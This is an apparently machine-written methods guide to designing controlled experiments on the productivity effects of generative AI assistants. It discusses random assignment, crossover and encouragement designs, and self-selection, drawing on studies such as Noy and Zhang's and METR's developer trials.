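# How to design a controlled experiment that measures productivity gains from generative AI assistants on routine office tasks

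## What the experiment measures and why it needs random assignment

A generative AI assistant is a program that drafts, summarizes or answers in response to requests typed in ordinary language. Some assistants are chatbots on a web page, such as ChatGPT, and others are built into software people already use, such as email or spreadsheet programs. Employers buy them hoping staff will finish office work faster. To test this, an experimenter gives the assistant to some people but not others, sets both groups the same work, and compares how long they take and how good the results are.

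The tasks are ordinary desk work, such as answering a customer who wants to move a delivery date, cutting a ten-page report to half a page, finding what the travel policy allows for a hotel, or turning a pasted list of expenses into a table with totals. "Routine" here means frequent and familiar. Economists often use the word more narrowly, for tasks that follow explicit rules a programmer could write down, as *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains in its review of the evidence. Writing a tactful email is not routine in that sense, even for someone who does it often.

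*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by the MIT economists Noy and Zhang, reports an early and much-cited experiment of this kind. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online and gave each two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second. The control group (the people without the assistant) took 27 minutes on average for the second task, and the AI group took 11 minutes less. Graders who did not know which group a text came from also gave the AI group better marks.

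### Time saved and output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* pages define labor productivity, for the whole US economy, as the ratio of real output to hours worked. The same definition works for one person if the quality of the output is held constant. Someone who answers twice as many emails by answering them badly has not become twice as productive. Time saved alone overstates the gain when quality falls, but in Noy and Zhang's experiment quality rose along with speed.

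People often confuse time saved per task with output per hour. If a task takes a fraction *s* less time, a worker can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as many in an hour. Noy and Zhang's 40% saving means 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many tasks per hour. A person completes 2.2 tasks an hour at 27 minutes each and 3.75 at 16 minutes each. This is the same increase, apart from rounding.

Finishing tasks in 40% less time means completing about 67% more of them per hour, not 40% more, which would need a time saving of only about 29%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues restate Noy and Zhang's result as participants finishing "about 40% faster", which a reader could take to mean either 40% less time or 40% more output. The confusion does little harm at small savings, since 10% less time means 11% more output. At an 80% saving, however, the true figure is five times the output and the mistaken one is 1.8 times.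 A careful write-up gives the average minutes in both groups, so that readers can calculate the change in output themselves.

Output per hour in this sense is also a measure of capacity, the number of such emails a person could write in an hour spent on nothing else. People may well use the time they save for something else. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including office clerks. About 37% said they would not do more of a task just because ChatGPT made it quicker.

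### The missing comparison

An employer wants to know how long Maria took to answer an email with the assistant and how long she would have taken without it. Nobody can observe both, because once she has answered the email she has already read it, thought about it and decided what to say. Timing a second attempt would not show how long a first attempt would have taken.

The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In his notation each person *u* has two potential results, $Y_t(u)$ with the treatment (here, the assistant) and $Y_c(u)$ without it, and the effect on that person is the difference between them:

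$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

We can observe only one of the two terms. Testing the same person twice solves this problem only under two assumptions, which Holland calls temporal stability (the result does not depend on when the test happens) and causal transience (the first test does not affect the second). These assumptions are plausible for a light switch but doubtful for a person writing emails, because people warm up, get bored and remember. Giving Maria a different email the second time keeps her from relying on her memory of the first, but one email may be harder than the other.

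Holland's other solution is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on Maria. The average effect equals the average result with the treatment minus the average result without it, and the two averages can come from different people. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on which people get the treatment and which don't.

### Why users and non-users will not do

Comparing workers who already use an assistant with workers who do not is the easiest way to estimate the two averages, but it can give misleading results. In an invented example, half the staff of an office are keen users, half never use the assistant, and everyone handles the same kind of email.

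| | Minutes with the assistant | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 15 (visible) | 20 (nobody sees this) |
| Non-users | unknown | 30 (visible) |

The assistant saves its users 5 minutes on a task that would otherwise take them 20, a saving of 25%. A manager who times both groups sees 15 minutes for users and 30 for non-users, and wrongly concludes that the assistant halves the time. The assistant accounts for only 5 minutes of that 15-minute gap. The keen users would have been 10 minutes faster anyway because of a confound, meaning anything besides the assistant that differs between the groups and affects the result.

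Comparing users with non-users can also understate the time saved. If the keen users were slower workers who needed 36 minutes alone and 27 with help, the assistant would save them 25% of their time, but they would appear only 10% faster than non-users who took 30 minutes.

Workers who use generative AI differ from those who don't, in ways that make it hard to guess which direction a comparison between them would be biased. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey, run between November 2023 and January 2024, to Danish government registers. Within the same occupation, each extra year of age was associated with a 0.7 percentage point lower chance of having used ChatGPT for work, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it. Users were also less experienced, which might make them slower. Yet they had earned slightly more before ChatGPT existed, which Humlum and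 Vestergaard read as a sign that more able workers took it up. Even among workers who believed that ChatGPT could halve the time for a task, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Employers' restrictions and a perceived lack of training held many of them back.

Comparing similar workers only partly corrects for these differences. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared men and women of similar age, experience and earnings who had the same workplace and mix of tasks, the gap in use shrank from 16 percentage points to 12 and no further. The remaining gap reflects something the registers do not record. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured traits, and registers do not cover traits such as how quickly a person writes or how much they dread starting a document.

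### What chance does

Random assignment uses something like a coin toss to decide who gets the assistant. Because the toss is unrelated to age, pay, writing speed or enthusiasm, the two groups can differ in these traits only by chance. The standard formulation, given in the methods paper *Description, prediction and causation*, is that random assignment leaves, on average, no differences between the people who receive a treatment and those who do not, which removes the threat of confounding. This applies to unmeasured traits as well as measured ones.

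If a coin toss decides which of the invented office's keen users get the assistant, those with it average 15 minutes and those without it average 20, so the comparison gives the correct time saving of 25%. The control group shows how long keen users take without the assistant, which no one could observe before.

Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, so the groups in any single study can still differ by chance. Noy and Zhang compared their two groups on 13 traits and found small but statistically significant differences on two, employment status and the share of human resources professionals. Chance could explain this, since 13 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or more such differences by chance alone about one time in seven. Drop-out, which was higher in the AI group, may also have contributed. The result held when they adjusted for both traits.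 Larger groups make chance imbalances smaller, but surveying more users and non-users doesn't remove the bias that comes from people choosing whether to use AI.

### Reading the result

If a coin toss assigns everyone in the invented office, including the non-users, to the AI group or the control group, the control group averages 25 minutes, midway between the keen half's 20 and the other half's 30. In the AI group, the keen half take 15 minutes and the other half, who ignore the assistant, still take 30, so the average is 22.5. The difference of 2.5 minutes, or 10%, is the effect of assignment. It compares the randomly assigned groups regardless of who used the assistant, so it is a fair estimate of what happens when an office gives the tool to everybody. A further calculation is needed to find the effect of use, which is the effect on people who use the assistant because they were offered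 it.

Noy and Zhang's main results are also effects of assignment. About 80% of their AI group chose to use ChatGPT on the second task, and between 10% and 20% of the control group used it too, so they describe their estimates as lower bounds on the effect of using it.

Effects on different measures come in different units, such as minutes and grade points. Researchers often put them on a common scale by dividing each effect by the measure's standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely results vary from person to person. In Noy and Zhang's study, the 11-minute time saving was 0.75 SD, so the SD of individual times was roughly 15 minutes. Grades rose by 0.45 SD. If grades follow a bell curve, a gain of that size lifts an average writer above about two thirds of the control group.

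The size of an SD depends on whose scores it is calculated from, though. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina reply to a boss's email about a business problem, with or without an assistant. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD among people with less education and by 0.834 SD among those with more. Both figures use the SD of the less-educated control group as the unit. Using another group's SD would give a different number for the same improvement, so comparing 1.242 with Noy and Zhang's 0.45 doesn't show that the newer assistant helped nearly three times as much.

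Because chance decides the groups, every estimate is partly luck, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much. If researchers ran the same study many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For a large sample, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues pooled three company experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that an AI coding assistant raised output by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3%. The interval therefore runs from about 6% to about 46%. That rules out "no effect", but even with a study ten times the size of most, a manager still can't tell whether to expect a barely noticeable gain or one large enough to change staffing plans.

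A narrow confidence interval around zero can be just as informative. The later study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect of AI chatbots on Danish workers' earnings or recorded hours, with intervals narrow enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance error. With ten thousand workers, the stopwatch comparison of users and non-users would give a very narrow interval around 50%, which is still twice the true saving.

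### Fair inside the study, true outside it

So far this section has dealt with internal validity, which is whether anything except the assistant made the groups differ. Random assignment does not help establish whether the result would hold for other people, tasks or offices, or for next year's assistant, which is called external validity. The medical paper *Making trials matter* points out that a trial can be free of bias and still have no relevance beyond the setting where it took place.

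According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials in medicine, entry criteria do not harm internal validity, because researchers apply them before randomizing, but they are central to external validity. An office experiment open only to fluent typists under thirty would make a fair comparison, but its results would be of little use to a firm whose staff are mostly around fifty. Similarly, if some people decline to take part, for instance because they refuse to work without AI, the comparison stays fair but the results apply less well to the staff as a whole.

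Researchers sometimes deliberately trade one kind of validity for the other. Cruces and colleagues gave up realism by running their experiment outside any firm. They wanted to compare education groups, and hiring had already sorted the people inside a firm by education. Noy and Zhang chose short, self-contained writing tasks that needed no knowledge of a particular company and no exact facts. They expected the effect in real jobs to be somewhat smaller.

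The wider evidence mostly fits that expectation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments in workplaces. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, found an average gain of 17% across many kinds of study, with some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies without random assignment. The survey results in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) are far lower, with a mean time saving of 1.9% across 156 work tasks. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis, while a few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer.

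The 1.9% and the 40% can both be right because they measure different things. The 1.9% is an average over all sorts of work, including physical coordination, while the 40% is for a writing task that suited the assistant well. The economist Alex Imas adds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) that participants in experiments often get instructions and training, while workers elsewhere choose for themselves whether to use the tool and may use it badly or for the wrong things. A firm would therefore be wrong to multiply the 40% by its whole payroll and budget for the result.

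A result's age also limits how far it applies. Noy and Zhang's participants used GPT-3.5, which could not look anything up and which many of them had never tried before. The comparison is as fair now as it was in 2023, but it measured the effect of that model on those participants.

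## Setting up the AI group and the control group

Noy and Zhang's design has aged much better than their result. It has two tasks, a sign-up step between them and three ways of paying people, and each part addresses a problem that arises in almost any such experiment.

### Noy and Zhang's design, step by step

Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers. Each writing task took 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality, an average of $17 an hour when Prolific's standard was $12.

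Both groups did the first task in the same way, without the assistant, to measure each person's baseline speed and quality. The two groups performed almost equally well. The control group averaged 26.1 minutes and a grade of 3.63 out of 7, and the future AI group averaged 26.6 minutes and 3.77.

The small difference in grades on the first task matters. On the second task, the control group averaged 3.80 and the AI group 4.53, but about a fifth of that 0.73 gap already existed on the first task. Without a baseline, the whole gap would have been attributed to the assistant. Noy and Zhang removed the initial difference by comparing how much each person changed from the first task to the second. The raw average times were 27 minutes for the control group and 17 for the AI group. The AI group had started out half a minute slower, which is one reason Noy and Zhang estimate a saving of 11 minutes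 rather than 10. For grades, their chart of the changes shows a gain of 0.41 SD, slightly below the 0.45 SD in their text.

A baseline task can also reduce chance error, though this depends on the analysis. Suppose results on both tasks have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $r$. Subtracting the first result $Y_1$ from the second result $Y_2$ leaves a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_2 - Y_1) = 2\sigma^2(1-r),$$

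while putting the first result into a regression as a predictor leaves $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$. Subtraction therefore helps only if $r$ is above 0.5. In Noy and Zhang's control group, the grades that the same grader gave to a person's two tasks correlated at 0.41. At that value the regression removes 17% of the variance and subtraction adds 18%. (Averaging several graders raises the correlation, so subtraction may have done no harm in their case.) In the AI group the correlation was only 0.14, because ChatGPT helped weak writers most, and the baseline predicted almost nothing. The regression is the safer default.

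The baseline also gives the experimenter a fair basis for excluding people, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) learned in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave 354 people a series of fraction problems, gave some of them a chatbot that already had the answers, and took it away for the last three problems. To remove people who could not do fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could get those answers from the chatbot. The exclusions, which included a simple attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the weakest people were dropped from the control group but stayed in the AI group. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%.

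Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, this time using three easy problems, done without AI at the start, to decide who stayed. The exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 12% and 13%, and the gap between the groups narrowed, with 71% in one and 77% in the other. Other changes between the two experiments may have contributed, but any rule for excluding participants should rely only on what they did before the groups were treated differently.

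While the AI group signed up for ChatGPT and received some guidance on it, the control group had to sign up for Overleaf, an online editor that scientists use to typeset papers. Overleaf is little help with a press release, and fewer than 5% of the control group reported using it. The Overleaf sign-up was a placebo that put both groups through the same interruption. If only the AI group had to create an account halfway through, its members would start the second task a little more tired and annoyed, and more of them might give up.

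The same idea works when an experiment takes the assistant away. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions its members had already seen. They removed it when the AI group lost its chatbot, so both groups saw something disappear from the screen.

A placebo sign-up gives both groups the same hassle but doesn't make them equally enthusiastic. Noy and Zhang's AI group knew it had received something interesting, and its members enjoyed the task about 0.5 SD more. A placebo can't equalize enthusiasm because people can see whether they are using a chatbot.

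An AI assistant changes how hard people choose to work. Someone paid a flat fee may hand in a passable memo that took one minute to produce, so the measured time saving would partly reflect indifference to quality. Noy and Zhang paid participants for quality and randomly assigned them to one of several pay schemes, independently of who got ChatGPT. The linear scheme paid $1 per grade point, and the convex scheme added $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The AI group saved about the same time under both, which is good evidence that the saving did not come from people making less effort when excellent work earned less. The result is weaker evidence about salaried staff because, as Noy and Zhang point out, office workers earn promotions over years and may gain from being seen to work hard.

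If a bonus depends on rank, participants should be ranked only against others in their own group. Cruces and colleagues sorted participants into three pay levels by comparing them only with people of similar education in the same group. If the two groups had been ranked together, the control group would have competed for money against people with an AI assistant and might have stopped trying.

Even with good incentives, the benefit of an AI assistant can be less time spent, better work or a mixture, depending on how people use the time it saves. Noy and Zhang therefore required a fifth of their participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so that only the grade could change. Grades rose by 0.33 SD in the AI group, but this arm had only about 90 people, so the uncertainty runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7 SD. The arm's AI and control groups also had different grades on the first task.

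The 15-minute limit in this arm also affected the two groups unequally. The control group normally took 27 minutes and the AI group 17, so the limit took away nearly half of the control group's time and very little of the AI group's. That ought to have widened the gap in grades, yet the estimated gap was smaller than in the main experiment. With so few people, the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance. An experimenter who wants to use a fixed time limit should make the arm much larger and choose a limit that is realistic for the job, such as the time a manager allows for a summary.

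### Randomizing people, tasks or teams

Noy and Zhang randomly assigned each person to one group and kept them there, so the control group's results couldn't include anyone already affected by using the assistant. The drawback is noise, because people write at very different speeds.

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the assistant, in random order, and so serves as their own comparison. If results with and without the assistant correlate at $r$, the variance of the estimated effect is $(1-r)/2$ times what the same number of people would give in two separate groups. Taking Noy and Zhang's 0.14 as the correlation, that comes to 0.43, so 100 people in a crossover give about the same precision as 230 in separate groups. Most of this gain comes from getting two results from each person. The correlation adds little because the assistant changes who does well at the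 task, so a person's results without it only weakly predict their results with it.

If everyone worked unaided first, practice would inflate the assistant's measured benefit and fatigue would reduce it. Randomizing the order keeps either from favoring one condition on average. The order of the tasks needs to vary too. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a crossover experiment with 60 participants and two programming tasks. It randomly assigned each person to one of four sequences, which covered every combination of which condition and which task came first.

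In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which students worked with and without ChatGPT, but not the order of the documents. The 34 students searched software specifications for badly worded requirements in two sessions a week apart, using ChatGPT in only one. Accuracy was more than 10% higher in the second session whichever way students had started, which Broccia and colleagues attributed to learning. But all the students checked the same video game's specification in the first session and another game's in the second, so the second may just have been easier. The comparison between working with and without ChatGPT still holds because half the students had ChatGPT for each document.

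The more serious risk is carry-over, where working with the assistant changes how someone later works without it. Suppose an email takes 20 minutes unaided, practice saves 2 minutes in the second session, and the assistant saves 8. Suppose also that people who used the assistant first are 2 minutes slower when they lose it.

| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then with the assistant | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
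| With the assistant, then unaided | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |

The time in the first row falls by 10 minutes and the time in the second rises by 8. The usual crossover estimate is half the difference between those changes, or 9 minutes, but the true saving is 8. In general, the estimate is off by half the carry-over. A crossover overstates the benefit if early use of the assistant harms later unaided work, and understates it if people learn from the assistant. Comparing only the first sessions, 20 minutes against 12, gives the correct saving but discards half the data.

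Evidence on the direction of carry-over is mixed. Liu and colleagues found harm after only 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. In their second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked it for answers did worst, though this comparison is weaker because they chose to use it that way. Cruces and colleagues found no harm when they removed the assistant after a business email task. Less-educated participants who had used it even did slightly better than the control group on unaided follow-up questions, by 0.17 SD. The two experiments used different tasks and different stakes. Liu and colleagues told participants there was no penalty for wrong answers, while Cruces and colleagues paid for correct ones. Neither result transfers safely to an office, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

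Broccia and colleagues also report carry-over. They found that students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions and those who started with it by about 7%, and concluded that students learned less when they started with ChatGPT. They may be right, but an experiment with only two sequences cannot establish this. One group gained ChatGPT in the second session and the other lost it, so the two would improve by different amounts even without carry-over. The two explanations can be separated only by relying on the assumptions of the statistical model.

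A gap between sessions, called a washout, lets fatigue fade, but participants keep what they learned. Two weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 34% of the former AI group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, against 18% of the control group. In a crossover, some of those people would have returned for their unaided session with a new habit of using AI. The sensible precaution is to plan a comparison of the groups' first sessions in advance, and to trust it if it disagrees with the estimate from both sessions.

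Rotation also works with more tasks and more tools. Michigan Law (2025) describes a trial in which 127 law students each did six tasks, such as an email to a client or a legal memo. They did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview model and two with Vincent, an assistant that draws on a legal database. According to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the plan was to randomly assign 153 students to three equal groups, so that 51 students would do each task under each condition. The resulting article, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, reports better work with both tools. Each task serves as its own control, which a simple two-group design with a few tasks can't offer. However, because students switch between tools, they may structure an unaided memo the way o1-preview structured their previous one.

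Researchers can also randomly assign each task to the AI or control condition, as the research organization METR has done with software developers. This suits participants who bring a long list of their own work.

Randomizing teams makes sense when people work together, since someone with an assistant will show colleagues what it can do or write their part of the report for them. But it reduces precision, because teammates resemble each other. The design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, measures this loss, where $m$ is the number of people measured per team and $\rho$ is how strongly teammates' results correlate. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, randomized 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap and found a $\rho$ of 0.14 on an individual task. In many pairs only one member handed in that task, so the design effect was just 1.05. In teams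 of ten, the same correlation gives a design effect of 2.26, so 200 people provide about as much information as 88 unrelated ones.

Farach and colleagues also had all the control pairs work in the morning and all the treated pairs in the afternoon, a mistake that adding more pairs would not fix. The treated pairs, who had to follow a set procedure for using Microsoft's Copilot together, scored 10.7 out of 22 on their joint document, while the control pairs, who used it as they liked, scored 15.6. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would need to be nearly three times as strong as the largest time-of-day effects in the psychology literature to explain this. That seems a fair answer about tiredness, but other things might have differed between the two sessions, such as the instructors or the quality of the connection, so both conditions should run in every session.

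### What each group may use

"With AI" and "without AI" can mean several things, and the choice changes what the experiment measures.

| Control group may use | AI group may use | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task page | The task page and one fixed assistant | The assistant against bare hands |
| Usual tools, no AI | Usual tools and one fixed assistant | What that product adds for someone with no AI |
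| Usual tools, no AI | Usual tools and any assistant | What permission to use AI adds |
| Anything, including other AI | The same, plus one new assistant | What the new product adds to what people already have |

Cruces and colleagues set the strictest rules. They told participants to stay on the task page and consult nothing else, and built a GPT-4.1 assistant into the AI group's version of the page. This works because their email task included all the information needed to answer it. For a task such as checking a travel policy, banning search would deprive the control group of a tool that office workers normally have, and so overstate the assistant's advantage.

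*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) describes an experiment on freelancers who manage login rules for company computer systems. Everyone could use web search and any AI tool they wanted, and half also saw the output of one specialized agent. This is the right comparison for a firm that is considering buying an additional tool for staff who already have a chatbot. It would understate the value of AI as such, because the control group can use AI too.

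If everyone in the AI group uses the same fixed assistant, the experimenter can state exactly which model they used and record every request. Broccia and colleagues instead let students use ordinary ChatGPT, where the model that answered depended on each student's subscription and how much they had already used it. Letting people choose their assistant is more realistic and lets them use what they know best, but the AI group then receives a mixture of treatments, and readers can't tell which product produced the gain.

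"Usual tools, no AI" is the most natural rule for an office, but it is the hardest to write down because search engines put AI summaries above their results and word processors offer to draft the next paragraph. The instructions need to specify which of these features count as AI, in words participants will understand, before anyone starts.

### Forbidding AI or encouraging it

An experimenter can ban the assistant in the control group, or let everyone choose whether to use it and encourage only a randomly chosen group to do so. The second approach is called an encouragement design.

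In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) recruited 1,041 British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The three tasks were improving a rude, badly spelled email, judging two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. Encouragement raised grades by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations and cut the time on every task. The median time for the email fell from 263 seconds to 182.

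By their own account, between two thirds and three quarters of the encouraged group used AI on each task, and well under 10% of the others did. These differences in grades are therefore effects of assignment. To estimate the effect of use, divide by the difference in the share of people who used the assistant:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of assignment}}{\text{share using it in the AI group} - \text{share using it in the control group}}$$

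In the invented office from the previous section, assignment to the AI group saved an average of 2.5 minutes, and half of that group used the assistant. The effect of using it is therefore 2.5/0.5, or 5 minutes, which matches the keen users' true saving.

The calculation changes one of Haslberger and colleagues' main conclusions. They report that younger people gained more than older ones. On the comprehension task, those aged 35 or under gained 1.47 points and those over 50 gained 0.97. But 81% of the younger people they encouraged used AI on that task, against 50% of the older ones. Dividing each gain by the difference in use between the encouraged and control groups (72 and 49 percentage points) gives about 2.0 points for both ages. The older participants who used ChatGPT seem to have gained as much as the younger ones who did, but fewer of them used it. A firm would respond to that by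 getting more people started, rather than worrying that the tool doesn't work for older staff.

The division is valid only if the instructions affect results solely through use of the assistant, which is doubtful when the two groups receive very different messages. Haslberger and colleagues stressed the chance of a bonus to the encouraged group and the threat of exclusion to the group they told not to use AI. A threat might make people more careful or more resentful.

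There is a hint of such an effect in the pilot by Haslberger and colleagues, which had a further control group that was told nothing about AI. Its answers were generally worse than the other groups', even though a substantial share of its members used ChatGPT anyway. The researchers dropped this group from the main experiment, which was reasonable because they wanted to compare AI with no AI. But a group left alone is the closest thing to an ordinary office, so it is the right control group for measuring what happens when management starts promoting the assistant.

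Banning AI in the control group creates a large difference in use between the groups, which makes an effect easier to detect. Only encouraging the AI group to use an assistant may create a small difference, especially now that many people use one without encouragement. On Haslberger and colleagues' comprehension task, the difference in use was 63 percentage points. If encouragement raised use by only 20 points, the effect of assignment would shrink to about a third, and detecting it would take about ten times as many people. A ban is usually better for a short online experiment, provided that people obey it. Encouragement suits workplaces where a ban would be unenforceable or would stop people doing their jobs.

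### Separating training from access

The AI group often gets more than access to an assistant. Cruces and colleagues also gave theirs a short tutorial and loaded the boss's report into the assistant beforehand. The control group got neither the tutorial nor the assistant until the end, when 62% asked to see both. The large gains in that experiment therefore reflect the combined effect of the assistant, the tutorial and the preloaded report. The practice exercise was simple and unrelated to the real task, so the tutorial is unlikely to have taught people how to solve the problem, but it may have affected how many used the assistant and how well.

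An experiment that gives the AI group both the assistant and training measures their combined effect, which is enough for an employer who would provide both. An employer deciding whether to pay for training on top of licences needs a third group. One group works without AI, one gets the assistant with only a login, and one gets the assistant with training. The difference between the first two groups estimates the effect of access, and the difference between the second and third estimates the effect of training. Splitting 300 people three ways instead of two raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%, and the training effect is probably smaller than the access effect, so the third group is worth adding only if someone will act on the result. If the training includes advice about the task itself, the control group should get that advice too.

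If everyone already has the assistant, an experiment can test the effect of training alone. Farach and colleagues did this in the second half of their day at Gap, where all participants had Copilot. Some got standard instruction in its features, and others got a course that presented it as a thinking partner. Average scores were 17.3 and 18.1 out of 20, respectively, a difference well within chance. The result is also hard to interpret because the people on the partnership course had just struggled with the joint procedure and began the second task with a lower opinion of AI. This kind of carry-over can bias a training comparison as easily as a crossover. A separate random assignment for the second task would have spread the frustrated pairs across both courses.

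### An arm in which the AI works alone

Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't leaves out the option of giving the assistant the task and using its output. This was mostly impractical in 2023, but current models can finish many routine office tasks from the instructions alone, so it is now a realistic option for employers on those tasks.

Noy and Zhang had their graders mark raw ChatGPT output as well as participants' work. ChatGPT improved participants' work, but people who used it scored no higher on average than the raw output. A third of the AI group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and longer editing was not associated with better grades. In a real office, people might improve on ChatGPT's output because a large part of their role is to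 supply facts about the company, which these tasks did not require.

The broader evidence supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine the results of 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 SD better than people working alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison, so most experiments could not have detected this shortfall.

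The 0.35 probably overstates the loss somewhat, because picking the better of two averages after seeing them tends to favor the luckier one. If a person alone and the AI alone were equally good, and each average came from 30 results, the winner would look about 0.1 SD better than it really was, and the combination would look that much worse by comparison. The studies also vary greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the direction matches what their earlier review found for older kinds of AI.

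The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), every worker became more accurate after seeing the AI's recommendations. But the AI alone was right 85% of the time, which no worker matched unaided. A worker who improved from 60% to 80% with the AI's help would still be less accurate than the AI alone.

An AI-alone arm is cheap because it needs no participants. The experimenter writes one set of instructions, fixes it before seeing any results, and runs each task many times, since a model's answers vary. The graders receive the outputs unlabelled and mixed in with everyone else's. The instructions should be the task text itself or what an ordinary employee would type, because a prompt refined by an expert would also test the expert's skill. The time recorded for this arm should include the minutes a person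 spends sending the request and deciding whether the answer is fit to use, since an employer would have to pay for that work.

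## Recruiting participants when many will not work without AI

A control group has to work without AI, and people who use AI every day are becoming reluctant to join one. When the research organization METR asked a software developer back for a second experiment in 2025, the developer answered "I'm torn", because "I really like using AI!" Another, according to METR (2026), compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

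Self-selection occurs when people or tasks enter or leave a study for reasons linked to how much the assistant would help. If the people AI helps most decline to take part, the experiment measures AI's effect only on those who join.

### Before the coin toss or after it

Self-selection can occur at three points. People choose whether to answer the invitation, whether to continue once they learn that they may have to work without AI, and which tasks to submit if the experimenter asks them to bring their own work.

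The comparison stays fair when people decline to take part before random assignment, because both groups lose the same kinds of people, but dropouts after assignment can make it unfair. In the invented office, the assistant cuts the keen half's time from 20 minutes to 15, and the other half take 30 minutes without it. Suppose the office has 100 staff and half of the keen users refuse to work without AI.

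| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses | 22.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Keen users refuse before the toss | 25 minutes | 26.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Keen users refuse after landing in the control group | 22.5 minutes | 26.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

The 1.7-minute estimate is the correct effect of assignment for the 75 people who stayed. It is smaller than the whole office's 2.5 minutes because keen users make up only a third of the sample. The 4.2-minute estimate is not correct for anybody, because the AI group kept all its keen users, who work faster even without AI, while the control group lost half of its keen users.

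People always volunteer before random assignment, so volunteering only limits how far the results apply. The same is true of consent if everyone agrees in advance to work in either group. If people decide whether to take part after learning they are in the control group, the comparison is biased. Similarly, if participants list their tasks before assignment and then complete all of them, the comparison is fair for those tasks.

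### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's two trials with software developers are the best-documented case of people opting out of an experiment and keeping some of their tasks out of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The researchers recruited 16 developers, partly through their professional networks and partly by approaching active contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

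Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, that should take no more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. They recorded their screens and reported their own working times.

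The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Across the 246 tasks, the ones with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts for predictions, and they expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The size of the slowdown depends on the calculation. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder, judging by the developers' earlier forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for that and got 19%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% from METR's public data, but calculated that the developers spent 24% more hours in total. With a method designed for small numbers of people, the interval around the 19% ran from just below zero to 42%. Lijo also found that the data are consistent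 with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. So AI probably slowed these developers down on average, but the trial can't show how many tasks it slowed.

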